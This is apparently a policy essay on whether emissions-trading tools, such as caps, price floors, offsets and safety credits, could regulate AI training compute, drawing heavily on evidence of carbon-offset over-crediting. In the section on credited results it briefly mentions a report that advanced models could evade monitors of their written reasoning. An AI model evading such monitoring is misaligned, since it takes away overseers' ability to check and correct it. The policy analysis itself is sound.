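RECLAIM shows that a rigid cap can fail in the opposite direction. It began with permits for 40 to 60 per cent more pollution than its plants produced, and nitrogen oxide permits cost between $500 and $1,000 a ton. The cap tightened each year. In 2000, California's electricity crisis forced local power stations to run much harder, and nobody had saved permits because the rules didn't allow banking. The price passed $60,000 a ton, and the authorities suspended the market for the power stations. A sudden jump in demand could put similar pressure on a compute cap, and the companies short of permits would be among the richest in the world.

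### How regulators repaired the price

In the second period of its emissions trading system, from 2008, the EU tightened the cap and let firms bank unused permits for later use. The permit price passed €20 in 2008 but fell when the financial crisis reduced output. By the autumn of 2011 it was €10, and it stayed between €5 and €10 for years. Banking kept the price above zero, but unused permits continued to accumulate.

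The EU eventually responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the unused permits that companies hold. If there are many more than 833 million, it holds back 24 per cent of the number counted from the next auctions. If companies held 1.5 billion, it would hold back 360 million. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled permits in the reserve above a certain limit, so the reserve can reduce the total number of permits as well as delay their sale.

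The permit price roughly tripled during 2018, after legislators had agreed to strengthen the reserve but before it had withdrawn any permits. This suggests traders were responding to the expected shortage, although other changes to the market at the same time make the reserve's effect hard to isolate.

RGGI used a simpler method, a price floor. The states refused to sell permits at auction below a minimum price, $1.86 a ton in 2010, and retired any that stayed unsold for three years. They also lowered the cap in 2014. The floor kept permits from becoming worthless while the cap was slack, and the auctions raised more than $1 billion, some of which paid for energy efficiency. RGGI and California also have a soft price ceiling, since they sell extra permits from a reserve when the price gets too high.

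A price floor would suit a compute market, because regulators are likely to misjudge demand. A price ceiling, which works by issuing more permits when prices rise too high, is much more dangerous. A few extra tonnes of carbon in an expensive year do little harm, but compute permits would probably be most expensive when companies were racing to train far more capable AI, which is the worst time to issue more.

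### Offsets and other rules under the cap

A cap can also loosen when the regulator accepts offsets in place of permits. The EU let companies cover part of their emissions with offsets from the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that issued credits for projects in poorer countries. Companies used these offsets heavily, which reduced demand for permits and helped push down the permit price. The EU later tightened its limits on offsets.

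California's original rules let offsets account for up to 49 per cent of the required reductions. Alder and Birch had to cut 60 units to get from 160 to 100, so under that rule they could buy 29 offsets and emit 129. If every offset is genuine, the effect on total emissions is the same as if they had cut to 100. If half are worthless, total emissions are about 15 units higher, though the cap still appears to hold. A compute cap that accepted credits for safety work would have the same weakness, because the extra compute would be certain but the safety benefit would depend on the quality of the credits.

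Other regulations can undermine a cap by lowering the permit price without reducing total emissions. If a government subsidises wind farms, for example, power stations need fewer permits and sell the spare ones to steelmakers, who then emit more. Schmalensee and Stavins partly blame such policies for the EU's low permit price. They make the same criticism of California's fuel standard, which forces refineries to make cuts that other companies can then avoid.

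AI permits would have the same problem. Suppose a regulator stopped one company's training run because it looked dangerous. The company would have spare permits, a rival could buy them, and total training compute would stay the same. To reduce the total, the regulator would have to cancel the spare permits.

### Where the pollution ends up

When Alder sells its permits to Birch, Birch goes on emitting 80 units. The location of the emissions doesn't matter for carbon dioxide, but with sulphur, the people who live near Birch don't benefit from Alder's cuts. Critics of the American sulphur market expected it to create "hot spots" of local pollution like this. Schmalensee and Stavins report that no significant ones appeared, and none appeared under RECLAIM either. RECLAIM barred plants near the coast from buying permits from plants further inland, because the wind would have carried the pollution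 across the region.

There is less evidence about carbon markets, which can affect local air because a coal plant emits soot as well as carbon dioxide. *Health co-benefits and trade-offs of carbon pricing* (Cuevas, Nachtigall and colleagues, 2024) found 58 publications on the health effects of carbon prices, all of them modelling studies.

With compute, the main danger could be a hot spot. If ten developers have 10 units each and nine sell theirs to the tenth, the total is still 100, but one developer can now do a training run ten times as large. Trading encourages this because permits go to whoever will pay most, which may well be the company planning the biggest run. Los Angeles restricted which trades companies could make, and a compute regulator could likewise block any trade that would allow a run above a certain size. Most of the protection against a catastrophe would then come from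 the size limit.

### How compute compares

Schmalensee and Stavins stress five features that the successful markets shared: large differences in the cost of cutting pollution, pollutants that mix well, a cap clearly below expected emissions, accurate monitoring and heavy penalties. A competitive market also needs many traders. Compute meets only one of these conditions reasonably well.

| Condition | In successful emissions markets | AI compute |
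|---|---|---|
| A measurable unit | A ton of sulphur dioxide | Meets it for chip-hours, with a fixed conversion between chips |
| Harm nearly independent of who emits | True of carbon dioxide, roughly true of sulphur | Fails: harm depends on the user, the purpose and the size of the run |
| Continuous monitoring | Meters at American power stations | Untested: companies keep records, but no regulator checks them for permits |
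| Many traders | About 3,200 generating units for sulphur, 11,500 emitters in the EU | Fails for the largest training runs |
| Penalties above the permit price | $2,000 a ton for sulphur | Untested: there is no permit price yet |
| Different costs of cutting back | Large, because of plants' age and distance from low-sulphur coal | Untested |
| A cap below expected use, based on good data | True of sulphur, false of the EU at first | Untested, and difficult because demand grows so fast |

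Christoph points out that cloud companies already track and bill compute by the chip-hour, which he compares to measuring emissions at a smokestack. The comparison is fair for counting compute but, as he concedes, not for measuring harm.

A regulator could tie the penalty to the permit price by copying RGGI, where a power station must hand in three permits for each one it is missing. The EU's first fine was instead fixed at €40 a tonne, and the permit price came close to that within about a year.

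The small number of traders is harder to fix. A regulator could add traders by including smaller AI companies, but they'd hold too few permits to affect the price of a very large run much.

Forecasting demand may be the hardest problem. European governments' forecasts were off by about 4 per cent, even in an industry that changes slowly. Suppose a compute regulator expects demand to triple each year and sets the cap for the second year a third below its forecast, at six times today's use. If demand only doubles each year, companies will want four times today's use, and the cap will have no effect. Metering errors add to the uncertainty, since even the 6 per cent error that Larsen and Dean hope auditors could achieve is larger than the surplus that brought down the EU permit price.

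A compute cap would also have to cut much deeper than carbon prices have. If the efficiency of algorithms doubles every nine months, cutting compute by 7.3 per cent, the estimated effect of the EU market on emissions, would delay progress by about a month. A cut of 16 per cent, like the one among French manufacturers, would delay it by a little over two months. Offsetting a full year of better algorithms would take a 60 per cent cut, nearly three times the largest effect that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found for any carbon price.

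## Earning credits through safety work

California let companies replace some of their carbon cuts with offsets. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer offset the added risk of expanding its capabilities research by doing extra safety research or paying someone else to do it. If the expansion adds 10 units of risk and the safety work removes 10, the developer hands in 10 credits and total risk stays the same.

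The offer is appealing because safety research would get more money and nobody would have to stop building anything. But the 10 units of risk removed are only an estimate. No regulator has tried this, so the evidence consists of a rough calculation, an argument among AI researchers and some small experiments in selling the credit for charitable work.

### What a crediting rule has to settle

The regulator first needs a unit for measuring safety work. Money is the easiest to check, since an auditor can read the accounts, but a developer that overpays for a useless project would earn more credits than one that runs a good project cheaply. If the unit is researcher-years, a developer can earn credits by moving its weakest staff into safety. Compute suits a scheme that already meters it, and some safety research needs a lot. Researchers at Anthropic who study the inner workings of models once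 wrote that finding every concept inside one of them would take much more compute than training the model did. Other useful work, such as designing a better test, needs hardly any compute and would earn hardly any credits. Money, staff and compute all measure effort, but the regulator wants a reduction in risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

Choosing the baseline is just as difficult. In the example company that Larsen and Dean describe, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research and 4 per cent to research with little effect on capabilities. Suppose the company has 100 units of compute this year and 200 next year, divided the same way. Its safety research grows from 4 units to 8, and its capabilities research from 64 to 128. If the baseline is last year's amount of safety research, the company earns 4 credits just for growing. It earns none if the baseline is last year's share,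 because the share is still 4 per cent.

Either baseline favours companies with a poor safety record. A company that raises its safety share from 2 to 6 per cent earns credits, while one that has spent 11 per cent for years gets nothing. A company that expected the scheme could also cut its safety work beforehand to lower its baseline. The regulator could avoid this by setting one standard share for everyone, but then the company at 11 per cent would earn credits for work it already does.

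Someone also has to issue the credits. Developers can't do it themselves, and a certifier that they choose and pay has a reason to be generous. Buyers won't keep the certifier honest either, because a developer that needs credits for a training run cares only whether the regulator accepts them, and will buy worthless ones if they are cheaper.

The exchange rate depends on how much risk a typical project removes. Requiring one chip-hour of safety research for each chip-hour of capabilities research assumes that the two have equal and opposite effects on risk. A regulator that expects one safety project in five to work could require five credits per unit of risk. That would be about right across many unrelated projects. But if the projects all rely on the same technique, they succeed or fail together, and four times out of five none of the added risk is offset.

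Finally, the rule has to cover credited results that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a regulator had issued credits in 2025 for methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The credits would have lost much of their value once OpenAI said that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors, but developers would already have used them to justify training runs.

A reserve would help only a little. Say developers earn 100 credits, and the regulator holds back 20 and lets them use 80. If a technique behind half of all the credits fails, 40 of the used credits are worthless, and the reserve has only 10 sound ones to replace them. The regulator could make developers replace the other 30 by cutting their compute the following year, but that wouldn't undo the earlier training. It could instead wait several years before issuing any credit, to see whether the result holds up. That is much safer,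 but few developers would plan a training run around credits that might arrive years later.

### What an offset would cost

A calculation posted on an online forum shows how much the price depends on a guess. It starts from a 2017 estimate by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that an extra $10 million could solve 1 per cent of the existential risk from AI, which implies that solving all of it would cost $1 billion. The post divides this among 20,000 AI researchers and gets $45,000 each, although the correct answer is $50,000. By this reasoning, if a safety researcher costs $100,000 a year, the industry should hire one for every two capabilities researchers.

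The table shows what happens if the guess is ten times too high or too low.

| Cost of removing 1% of the risk | Cost of removing all of it | Charge per AI researcher | Safety researchers that would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 million | $5,000 | 1 for every 20 AI researchers |
| $10 million | $1 billion | $50,000 | 1 for every 2 |
| $100 million | $10 billion | $500,000 | 5 for every 1 |

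In the first row, a company could pay the charge out of its recruitment budget, while in the last row the world would need 100,000 safety researchers. A tenfold error is quite possible, because nobody has observed how much spending $10 million reduces AI risk.

The calculation has other problems. The post presents the charge as annual, but by its own logic $1 billion would remove all the risk in the first year, so the charge would be needed only once unless the risk came back. The post also assumes that the last 1 per cent of the risk costs as much to remove as the first. If each $10 million instead removes 1 per cent of whatever risk remains, $1 billion leaves 37 per cent of the risk in place, and no amount of money removes it all. The post acknowledges that it takes the estimates literally, and its author asks for a better calculation.

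### Can employees offset their own work?

In 2026 a safety researcher at OpenAI proposed a pledge for safety staff at AI companies. Staff would promise not to work on capabilities, to take on a project only if they thought it did more good than harm, and to stay in touch with people outside the companies who would criticise their ideas. One reader suggested that employees instead pledge to donate to safety causes to offset some of the harm from capabilities work, and asked what percentage of a salary would make the effects cancel out.

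One participant guessed about 100 per cent on average, with a lot of variation. They thought a unit of safety research does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities research does harm, but that safety research is hard to buy with money. A figure of 100 per cent would then mean that a dollar buys only a twentieth as much safety research as capabilities research.

The reader who suggested the donations thought 10 per cent might be enough if everyone gave it. The reader estimated that companies spend roughly 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and the donations would bring the ratio down to about 10 to 1. That works only if all the capabilities money goes on salaries. If salaries are a tenth of it and the rest goes on chips and power, donations would add 10 units of safety spending for every 1,000 spent on capabilities, and the ratio would fall to about 90 to 1.

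Supporters pointed out that people already accept carbon offsets, and that companies pay taxes or buy licences for noise and pollution. Critics replied that the law doesn't let people offset a murder, and that nobody can offset creating something that ends the world. One supporter answered that very few people consider capabilities work morally equal to murder. That seems right, but it doesn't address the second objection. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a small share of it may far outweigh anyone's salary.

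I think another critic's objection is more useful for designing a scheme. Someone who works on safety at an AI company and donates to similar work is backing the same judgment twice. If that judgment is wrong, the donation adds to the harm instead of cancelling it. A better offset would fund people who expect the company's approach to fail. A credit scheme could have the same problem if developers bought most of their credits from researchers who shared their views.

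Participants also doubted that donations would change how employees behave. Employees who donate to causes they value still have a reason to earn as much as possible, and so to do what the company asks. One participant said that to resist this pressure, they would have to "burn" nearly everything above about $100,000 a year by giving it to a random, ineffective charity. This would fund no safety research, but it would make refusing a bad project or leaving easier. The researcher's original pledge is meant to prevent the harm that an employee's work does, rather than repair it through donations.

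### Required shares are not credits

Several writers would instead make companies use a minimum share of their compute for safety. Under that rule, if a company with 100 units of compute raised its safety use from 25 units to 30, it would have 5 fewer for everything else. Under a credit scheme, those 5 units would earn it permission to do more capabilities research.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies to commit to a 25 per cent share by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and to more after that. The 25 per cent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. The trigger comes from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the 2026 Binance hack, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion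 to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

ptd then assumes that every 5 points on the index double the danger. It takes about 7.3 doublings to get from $4.5 billion to $700 billion, which is about 36 points, so the danger reaches the scale of Chernobyl at roughly 205. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear figure is also a weak guide, because a power company buys containment buildings that engineers know how to build, whereas much AI safety research is a search for methods that may not exist.

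Even so, 25 per cent would be a big change. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 8 per cent of its compute on non-capabilities research and misuse screening combined, and would spend only 22 per cent even after the slowdown they propose. But ptd says the demand looks like "a bad joke" beside plans that limit research compute to under 20 per cent, because AI that outperforms top human experts may arrive at about 210 points. The hope is that companies might agree to the demand and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

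The wording of such a commitment matters. In 2023 OpenAI committed 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. Many people understood this as a promise to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI later denied this and said the commitment was to AI safety in general. The 20 per cent also applied to a fixed stock of compute. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 per cent of its 2023 stock is only 2.5 per cent of what it has in 2026.

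Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can give safety research a larger share of its compute by taking it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for them. A developer that earns credits in order to expand its capabilities research gives up that extra time.

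### Selling a surplus

A minimum share of compute for safety becomes a credit scheme if companies above the minimum can sell their surplus to companies below it. Suppose two developers, Elm and Fir, each have 100 units of compute and must use 25 for safety research. Elm already uses 35, and Fir uses 15. If they can't trade and Elm changes nothing, Fir must add 10 units, which raises their combined safety compute from 50 to 60. If they can trade, Fir can buy Elm's surplus of 10, and both comply without doing any more safety research, so the total stays at 50.

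The usual argument for trade is that Elm may be better at safety research than Fir, and might expand its research further if it could sell more credits. But unlike a cut in carbon, safety research may help only where it is done, since a method Elm develops for its own models may not work on Fir's. For Fir's models to benefit, Elm would at least have to publish the method, and Fir would have to use it. The trade would also let Fir, the less careful company, spend more of its compute on capabilities.

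Nobody seems to have proposed tradable safety shares. AI Futures Project's minimum share, like ptd's, is a requirement for each company. IFP's proposal is closer to a payment scheme. It would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company passed a threshold, it would get incentives to move resources out of that research and into safety, protecting society, or spreading the use of existing AI. This differs from an offset because the company has to cut its risky research to earn the reward. A regulator could check that reduction even if nobody could value the new safety work.

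### Paying for work after it is finished

A regulator that can't judge safety research in advance could wait and reward what worked. *Certificates of impact* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a market for this. Anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it and sell all or part of that certificate. Buyers treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the work, so they should pay as much as they would have paid to make the work happen. For example, investors could fund a malaria vaccine and, if it succeeds, receive the certificate and sell it to a philanthropist.

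The proposal leaves each buyer to judge what a certificate is worth. That might work for philanthropists, who lose money if they misjudge it, but it wouldn't work for developers that wanted certificates only as permission to take more risk. The same reduction in risk might also be counted twice. *Certificates of Impact* explains that the buyer can claim credit for the project after the sale, but a foundation that paid for a safety project might still claim credit after a developer bought the certificate to offset a training run.

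In a small first trial, Christiano and Grace offered to spend $10,000 on certificates over several rounds. Later, Manifund, a funding platform, built a website where investors could buy shares in charitable projects and get paid if the project later won a prize. Its two biggest early rounds centred on forecasting. In a 2024 round, investors could choose from more than 50 proposals, some of them on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The funds that had agreed to consider awarding prizes after a year gave out a total of between $5 million and $33 million annually, though only part of that was likely to go to these projects.

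Manifund's retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?*, reports that the plan to prove the idea with small tests "didn't pan out". Few people have both the skill and the time to assess projects as an investor would, and at a small scale the market wasn't worth the complication. After the first investments, Manifund also had nothing to do for six months while the projects ran. Nobody signed up for a session on the subject that the retrospective's author offered at a 2026 conference where Christiano was speaking.

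Manifund still thinks impact markets are the best way to coordinate large amounts of charitable money, and it blames the small scale of the trials more than the idea itself. That may be fair, but Manifund doesn't report how much risk any of the AI projects removed, which a regulator would need to know. It now suggests that many founders could get most of the benefits by setting up an ordinary company, which can already sell shares and take payment for results.

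### Work that would have happened anyway

One reader of the retrospective objected that most of the work such a market pays for would have happened without it. Christiano had raised a similar problem in 2014. If some physicists would have to go out of their way to avoid contributing to cosmology, a cosmology fund that buys their certificates changes nothing, except that it might get them to publish in a form cosmologists can use.

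AI companies do a lot of safety work for ordinary business reasons. Customers want models that follow instructions, and no company wants its product to help with a crime. The remaining safety work may depend on how much a company is willing to give up for it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If such a developer has a safety budget of 10 units and can earn credits for 4 units of testing, it may take those 4 from safety work that earns no credits. It would then receive credits without increasing its total safety effort. Redwood warns that developers don't always choose safety measures by weighing safety against usefulness in this way, so credits could displace less of the other work than this example suggests.

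Paying an outside group doesn't solve the problem, because the developer's money may replace a donor's. *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, written while the crypto exchange FTX was becoming a major donor, cites a report that the Long-Term Future Fund had offered to pay for every good AI proposal that another grant programme received. A developer who paid for one of those projects to earn a credit would have added little, except by freeing the fund's money for other work. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and many projects suddenly needed money. A payment that added almost nothing in the spring could have made a real difference by the winter, but a regulator with a fixed baseline would have treated both payments the same.

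### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Some safety research makes AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models more polite and less likely to produce harmful text, but also helped turn them into successful products. One participant in the pledge debate said RLHF had sped up the AI race a lot. The researcher who proposed the pledge said it would have ruled out direct work on improving RLHF. Another participant replied that future alignment techniques will also advance both safety and capabilities, so people who refuse to help with capabilities won't contribute much to safety either.

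A regulator could increase risk by awarding credits for safety work without counting the risk that the same work adds by advancing capabilities. Suppose a project removes 5 units of risk but adds 7 by speeding up capabilities, for a net increase of 2. If it also earns 5 credits and a developer uses them to add 5 more units, risk rises by 7 in total, while the accounts show no change. Minimum shares have the same weakness in Gan's model. Committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

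Larsen and Dean count mixed work as capabilities research. If a regulator applied that rule to credits, it would be safe but harsh, because RLHF and many of the techniques developers are most likely to use would earn nothing. A more generous rule would require an estimate of the work's effects on both safety and capabilities. The researcher behind the pledge thinks the average safety work at AI companies is "probably bad" on balance, which would mean that the average credit should have a negative value.

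The strict rule would also give developers a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety research. Larsen and Dean's example company could double its reported safety research by relabelling one sixteenth of its capabilities research. If auditors could miss relabelled work amounting to 6 per cent of the company's total compute, it could report 10 per cent as safety research instead of 4 and earn credits for the difference without doing any new safety work.

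### Results that nobody can score yet

The value of even an honest project with no effect on capabilities may take years to become clear, and a discussion on Astral Codex Ten shows how judges struggle with this. One participant gave a project a 5 to 10 per cent chance of being worth more than $1 million. Another replied that "100% chance of $50k" sounded ludicrous but a 5 per cent chance of $1 million sounded reasonable, although both have the same expected value. They added that the estimate still depended mostly on what the project might achieve later, which is odd for a scheme meant to reward results.

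This problem is severe in AI safety because much of the work is meant to control systems that don't exist yet. A regulator could offer prizes for results that it can check now, such as a demonstrated flaw in a safeguard or a test that other researchers can repeat. Prizes don't require anyone to estimate how much catastrophic risk the work removes. A prize for a useless result would waste money, but it wouldn't let a developer take more risk, as a credit would.

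## What carbon offsets achieved, including those AI companies buy

Researchers have been checking carbon offsets for more than twenty years, while nobody has yet had to score an AI safety credit. Carbon offsets should also be simpler to assess, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is much easier to measure than a reduction in AI risk. Each carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has supposedly kept out of the air or removed from it. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, count about 5.2 billion credits issued so far and conclude that the most widely used programmes greatly overestimate their effect, often by a factor of five to ten or more.

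### From baseline to retirement

A project developer first chooses a registry, such as Verra or Gold Standard, and one of the registry's accepted methods for calculating reductions. The developer uses the method to set a baseline and hires an auditor to check the plan. Once the project is running, the developer measures the results, an auditor checks them, and the registry issues the credits, which brokers often resell. When the final buyer *retires* the credits, the registry marks them as used so nobody can resell them, and the buyer subtracts the tonnes from its own emissions.

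Suppose a project aims to stop farmers clearing a tropical forest. The baseline is that they would clear 100 hectares a year. They would actually have cleared 40 without the project, and they clear 30 with it, so the project saves 10 hectares but earns credits for 70. The developer also estimates that each hectare holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide when the true figure is 400. Half of the clearing that the project prevents moves to the next valley, but the developer deducts only 6 per cent for this leakage.

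The registry issues 32,900 credits a year (70 × 500 × 0.94), but the real saving is 2,000 tonnes (10 × 400 × 0.5), so it issues about 16 credits for every tonne actually saved. The baseline error alone inflates the count sevenfold, and the two smaller errors together more than double it again.

The smaller errors in this example are realistic. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 12 forest projects whose carbon estimates were 23 to 30 per cent above those in the scientific literature. Romm and colleagues describe a study of 86 forest projects, of which 29 claimed no leakage and 28 deducted a median of 6 per cent for it. California deducts 20 per cent for leakage from its forest offsets, although published studies of reduced logging in the United States support deducting 80 per cent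 or more. A claimed saving of 100 tonnes therefore earns 80 credits in California, when those studies would support at most 20.

An auditor should catch such errors, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Developers also did so under Joint Implementation, a United Nations offset scheme for richer countries, where one firm, Bureau Veritas, audited the projects behind 78 per cent of the credits. Romm and colleagues cite a random sample in which 77 per cent of the projects Bureau Veritas approved made implausible claims of additionality. Among projects approved by other auditors, 12 per cent made implausible claims and another 46 per cent made questionable ones. Registries have little reason to be stricter, since they earn fees on the credits they issue.

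Retiring a credit can mislead people even if the credit is sound. Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro (2026) point out in *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* that most credits pay someone to avoid emitting. If a buyer emits one tonne and pays someone else not to emit another, the total falls from two tonnes to one. To bring it to zero, the buyer would have to pay to remove a tonne from the air.

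### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues found 14 studies that compared credited projects with a credible control, such as similar land or households outside the project. The studies covered 2,346 projects, which had received 972 million credits. Probst and colleagues divided the reductions the studies estimated by the number of credits. By this measure, about 812 million credits probably didn't represent real reductions and roughly 16 per cent did, though the share varies enormously between types of project.

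| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Farms with credits were no less profitable than farms without |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% | Owners who already logged less than average signed up |
| Efficient cookstoves | 10.8% | Developers overstated how much wood the stoves saved |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride (SF<sub>6</sub>) | 16.4% | Plants produced more gas so that they could destroy it |
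| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | Baselines exaggerated future clearing |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68.3% | The same as for SF<sub>6</sub>, but milder |

The American forest projects show how a baseline can fail even when nobody lies. Regulators often set the baseline at the average amount of carbon per hectare for that kind of forest in the region. If the average is 100 tonnes and an owner's forest already holds 130, the owner can earn 30 credits per hectare without changing anything. Owners like this have the most to gain from joining, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. One study of 90 projects found that the enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades before it joined.

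HFC-23 and SF<sub>6</sub> are very powerful greenhouse gases that come from chemical plants. Plants rarely have a business reason to destroy them, so most offset projects that did so were additional, meaning they wouldn't have happened without the credits. But the credits were valuable enough to make the waste gas worth producing. Some plants abruptly increased their output of it when they could earn more credits, and two others produced less during periods when they couldn't claim any.

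The 16 per cent figure could be too low or too high. Probst and colleagues counted a reduction as zero if it was not statistically significant, which could hide a small real effect. But several of the studies ignored leakage, and the estimate leaves out double counting and the risk that forests burn down later. It covers only 19 per cent of the credits issued, and they found no suitable studies for some sectors, including waste management. That sector includes capturing methane from landfill, one of the few project types that Romm and colleagues think can avoid the worst problems.

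### Wind farms that needed no help

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, identified wasted credits without guessing developers' intentions. They studied over 1,000 wind farms in India, some of which received credits from the UN's Clean Development Mechanism. If a company built a farm without credits on a less windy site further from a grid connection, a farm with credits on a better site would probably have been worth building anyway.

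By this test, at least 52 per cent of the approved credits went to wind farms that developers would very likely have built without them. The figure is a minimum because the method counts a farm only when a worse one was built without credits. The method could still misjudge some farms, for instance if the worse site had cheap land that the researchers didn't know about. Polluters under binding limits bought these credits and used them to emit more, so Calel and colleagues conclude that the sales substantially raised global emissions.

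Wind farms cost a lot to build and earn most of their money from selling electricity. Carbon credits usually add little to that income, and their price can collapse before the farm has paid off its loans, so they rarely affect whether a bank will lend. A safety credit that covered a few per cent of a project's cost would probably have just as little influence on an AI company's decisions.

### Forests that lost fewer trees, or didn't

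West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, tested 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of unprotected forests that had lost trees at about the same rate before the project began. If the mix then lost 5 per cent of its trees and the project site lost 3 per cent, they credited the project with the difference. Unlike the developer's baseline, this comparison uses actual tree loss in nearby forests during the project, so it includes the effects of changes in crop prices or government policy.

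West and colleagues discarded sites without a well-matched control, which left 26. Only six, none of them in Africa, showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had expected to earn up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimate that only 5.5 million of these, or 6.2 per cent, would have represented real reductions. By November 2021, buyers had used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects, nearly three times the estimated real reduction. These figures come from a preprint, but the version published in *Science*, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, also concludes that most projects did not significantly reduce deforestation and that the others reduced it much less than they claimed.

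Verra, which certified the projects, questioned the study's method but recognised areas for improvement, according to the campaign group Third World Network. The criticism has some basis, because results depend heavily on which forests researchers choose as controls. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of reviews, cites a study in which 40 projects cut deforestation by 47 per cent relative to similar land. But little forest was being lost anyway. By West and colleagues' account of that study, annual loss was 0.2 per cent of the forest instead of 0.4 per cent, still a much smaller saving than the projects had claimed.

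Probst and colleagues compared the two teams' results. Across all the projects each team studied, West's results imply that 8.2 per cent of credits were real, and the other team's imply 42 per cent. For the 26 projects that both studied, the figures are 10.5 and 18.5 per cent, so much of the gap comes from the choice of projects. The teams' scores for individual projects correlate only moderately (0.4). A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that forest credits are inflated on average, but much less confident about which ones to reject.

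Later work has found real but partial gains. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to evaluate 52 projects in 12 countries, and 19 per cent met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that these projects protected forest but oversold their credits tenfold. At that rate, a company that used the credits to justify ten tonnes of emissions would have offset one, though a donor might still be happy with the project.

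These reviews are less independent than they look. Romm and colleagues rely partly on Probst and colleagues, who pooled West's studies, and West also co-wrote both Probst's and Swinfield's papers. The finding of widespread over-crediting is still convincing because studies of wind farms, stoves and chemical plants also reached it, using quite different methods.

### Why asking for 6.25 credits doesn't work

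If only 16 per cent of credits represent real emission reductions, a regulator might keep the scheme but require more credits per tonne. Covering one tonne would take 1 ÷ 0.16 = 6.25 credits, so a company that emits 100 tonnes would need 625. These would offset its emissions if it bought the same mix of credits that Probst and colleagues studied.

But the real reduction depends on which credits a company buys. If all 625 came from plants that destroy HFC-23, they would represent 427 real tonnes, over four times as much as necessary. If they came from cookstoves, they would represent about 68 tonnes, and if they came from Chinese wind farms, zero. The cheapest credits are likely to be the most popular, and Panizza and colleagues find that renewable-energy credits are the cheapest.

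A separate rate for each project type would help, with 1.5 credits per tonne for HFC-23, 9.3 for cookstoves and no wind credits accepted. But the rate for forests would be 12.2 if the regulator relied on West's work and 2.4 if it relied on the more favourable study. Within any type, the seller also usually knows more than the regulator about whether the project needed the money.

Discounting credits can also drive the genuine ones out of the market. Suppose 16 of every 100 credits are genuine and cost $10 each to produce, the other 84 are worthless and cost $1 each, and a company will pay up to $30 to cover a tonne. If it needs one credit per tonne, it can afford a genuine one. If it needs 6.25, so that one is genuine on average, it will pay at most $4.80 for each. That is less than a genuine credit costs to produce, so sellers of genuine credits leave the market. A larger discount wouldn't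 help then, because all the remaining credits are worthless.

Economists call this the *lemons* problem, after a paper on used cars in which buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay enough for a good one. *Offsetting Carbon with Lemons*, by Manshadi, Monachou and Morgenstern, applies the idea to carbon credits and to the certification meant to solve the problem. A discount works only if the regulator can tell sellers apart, in which case it could simply refuse the bad credits.

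Higher offset prices aren't a reliable remedy either. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets*, Globus-Harris and Karney (2026) model a whole economy, including how offset payments affect other markets, and find that raising the offset price can increase or reduce total emissions. Many versions of their model produce over-crediting, but under-crediting is also possible.

### The case for repair

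*Carbon offset markets must learn to mitigate the risk of overcrediting* (Cabiyo and Field, 2025) treats over-crediting as a structural risk that the market has to manage. Aldy and Halem (2024), in *The Evolving Role of Greenhouse Gas Emission Offsets in Combating Climate Change*, note that governments, firms and universities with ambitious emission targets are creating demand for offsets, despite concerns about additionality, permanence and double counting. If these buyers are going to buy offsets anyway, that is one reason to try to make the credits better.

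The most promising fixes replace forecasts with measurements. One Gold Standard cookstove method meters stove or fuel use directly, whereas other methods rely largely on surveys, in which people may say what the developer wants to hear. Metering would detect problems like those in one trial in India, where 40 per cent of households that received a new stove also kept using the old one, and researchers found no significant fall in firewood use.

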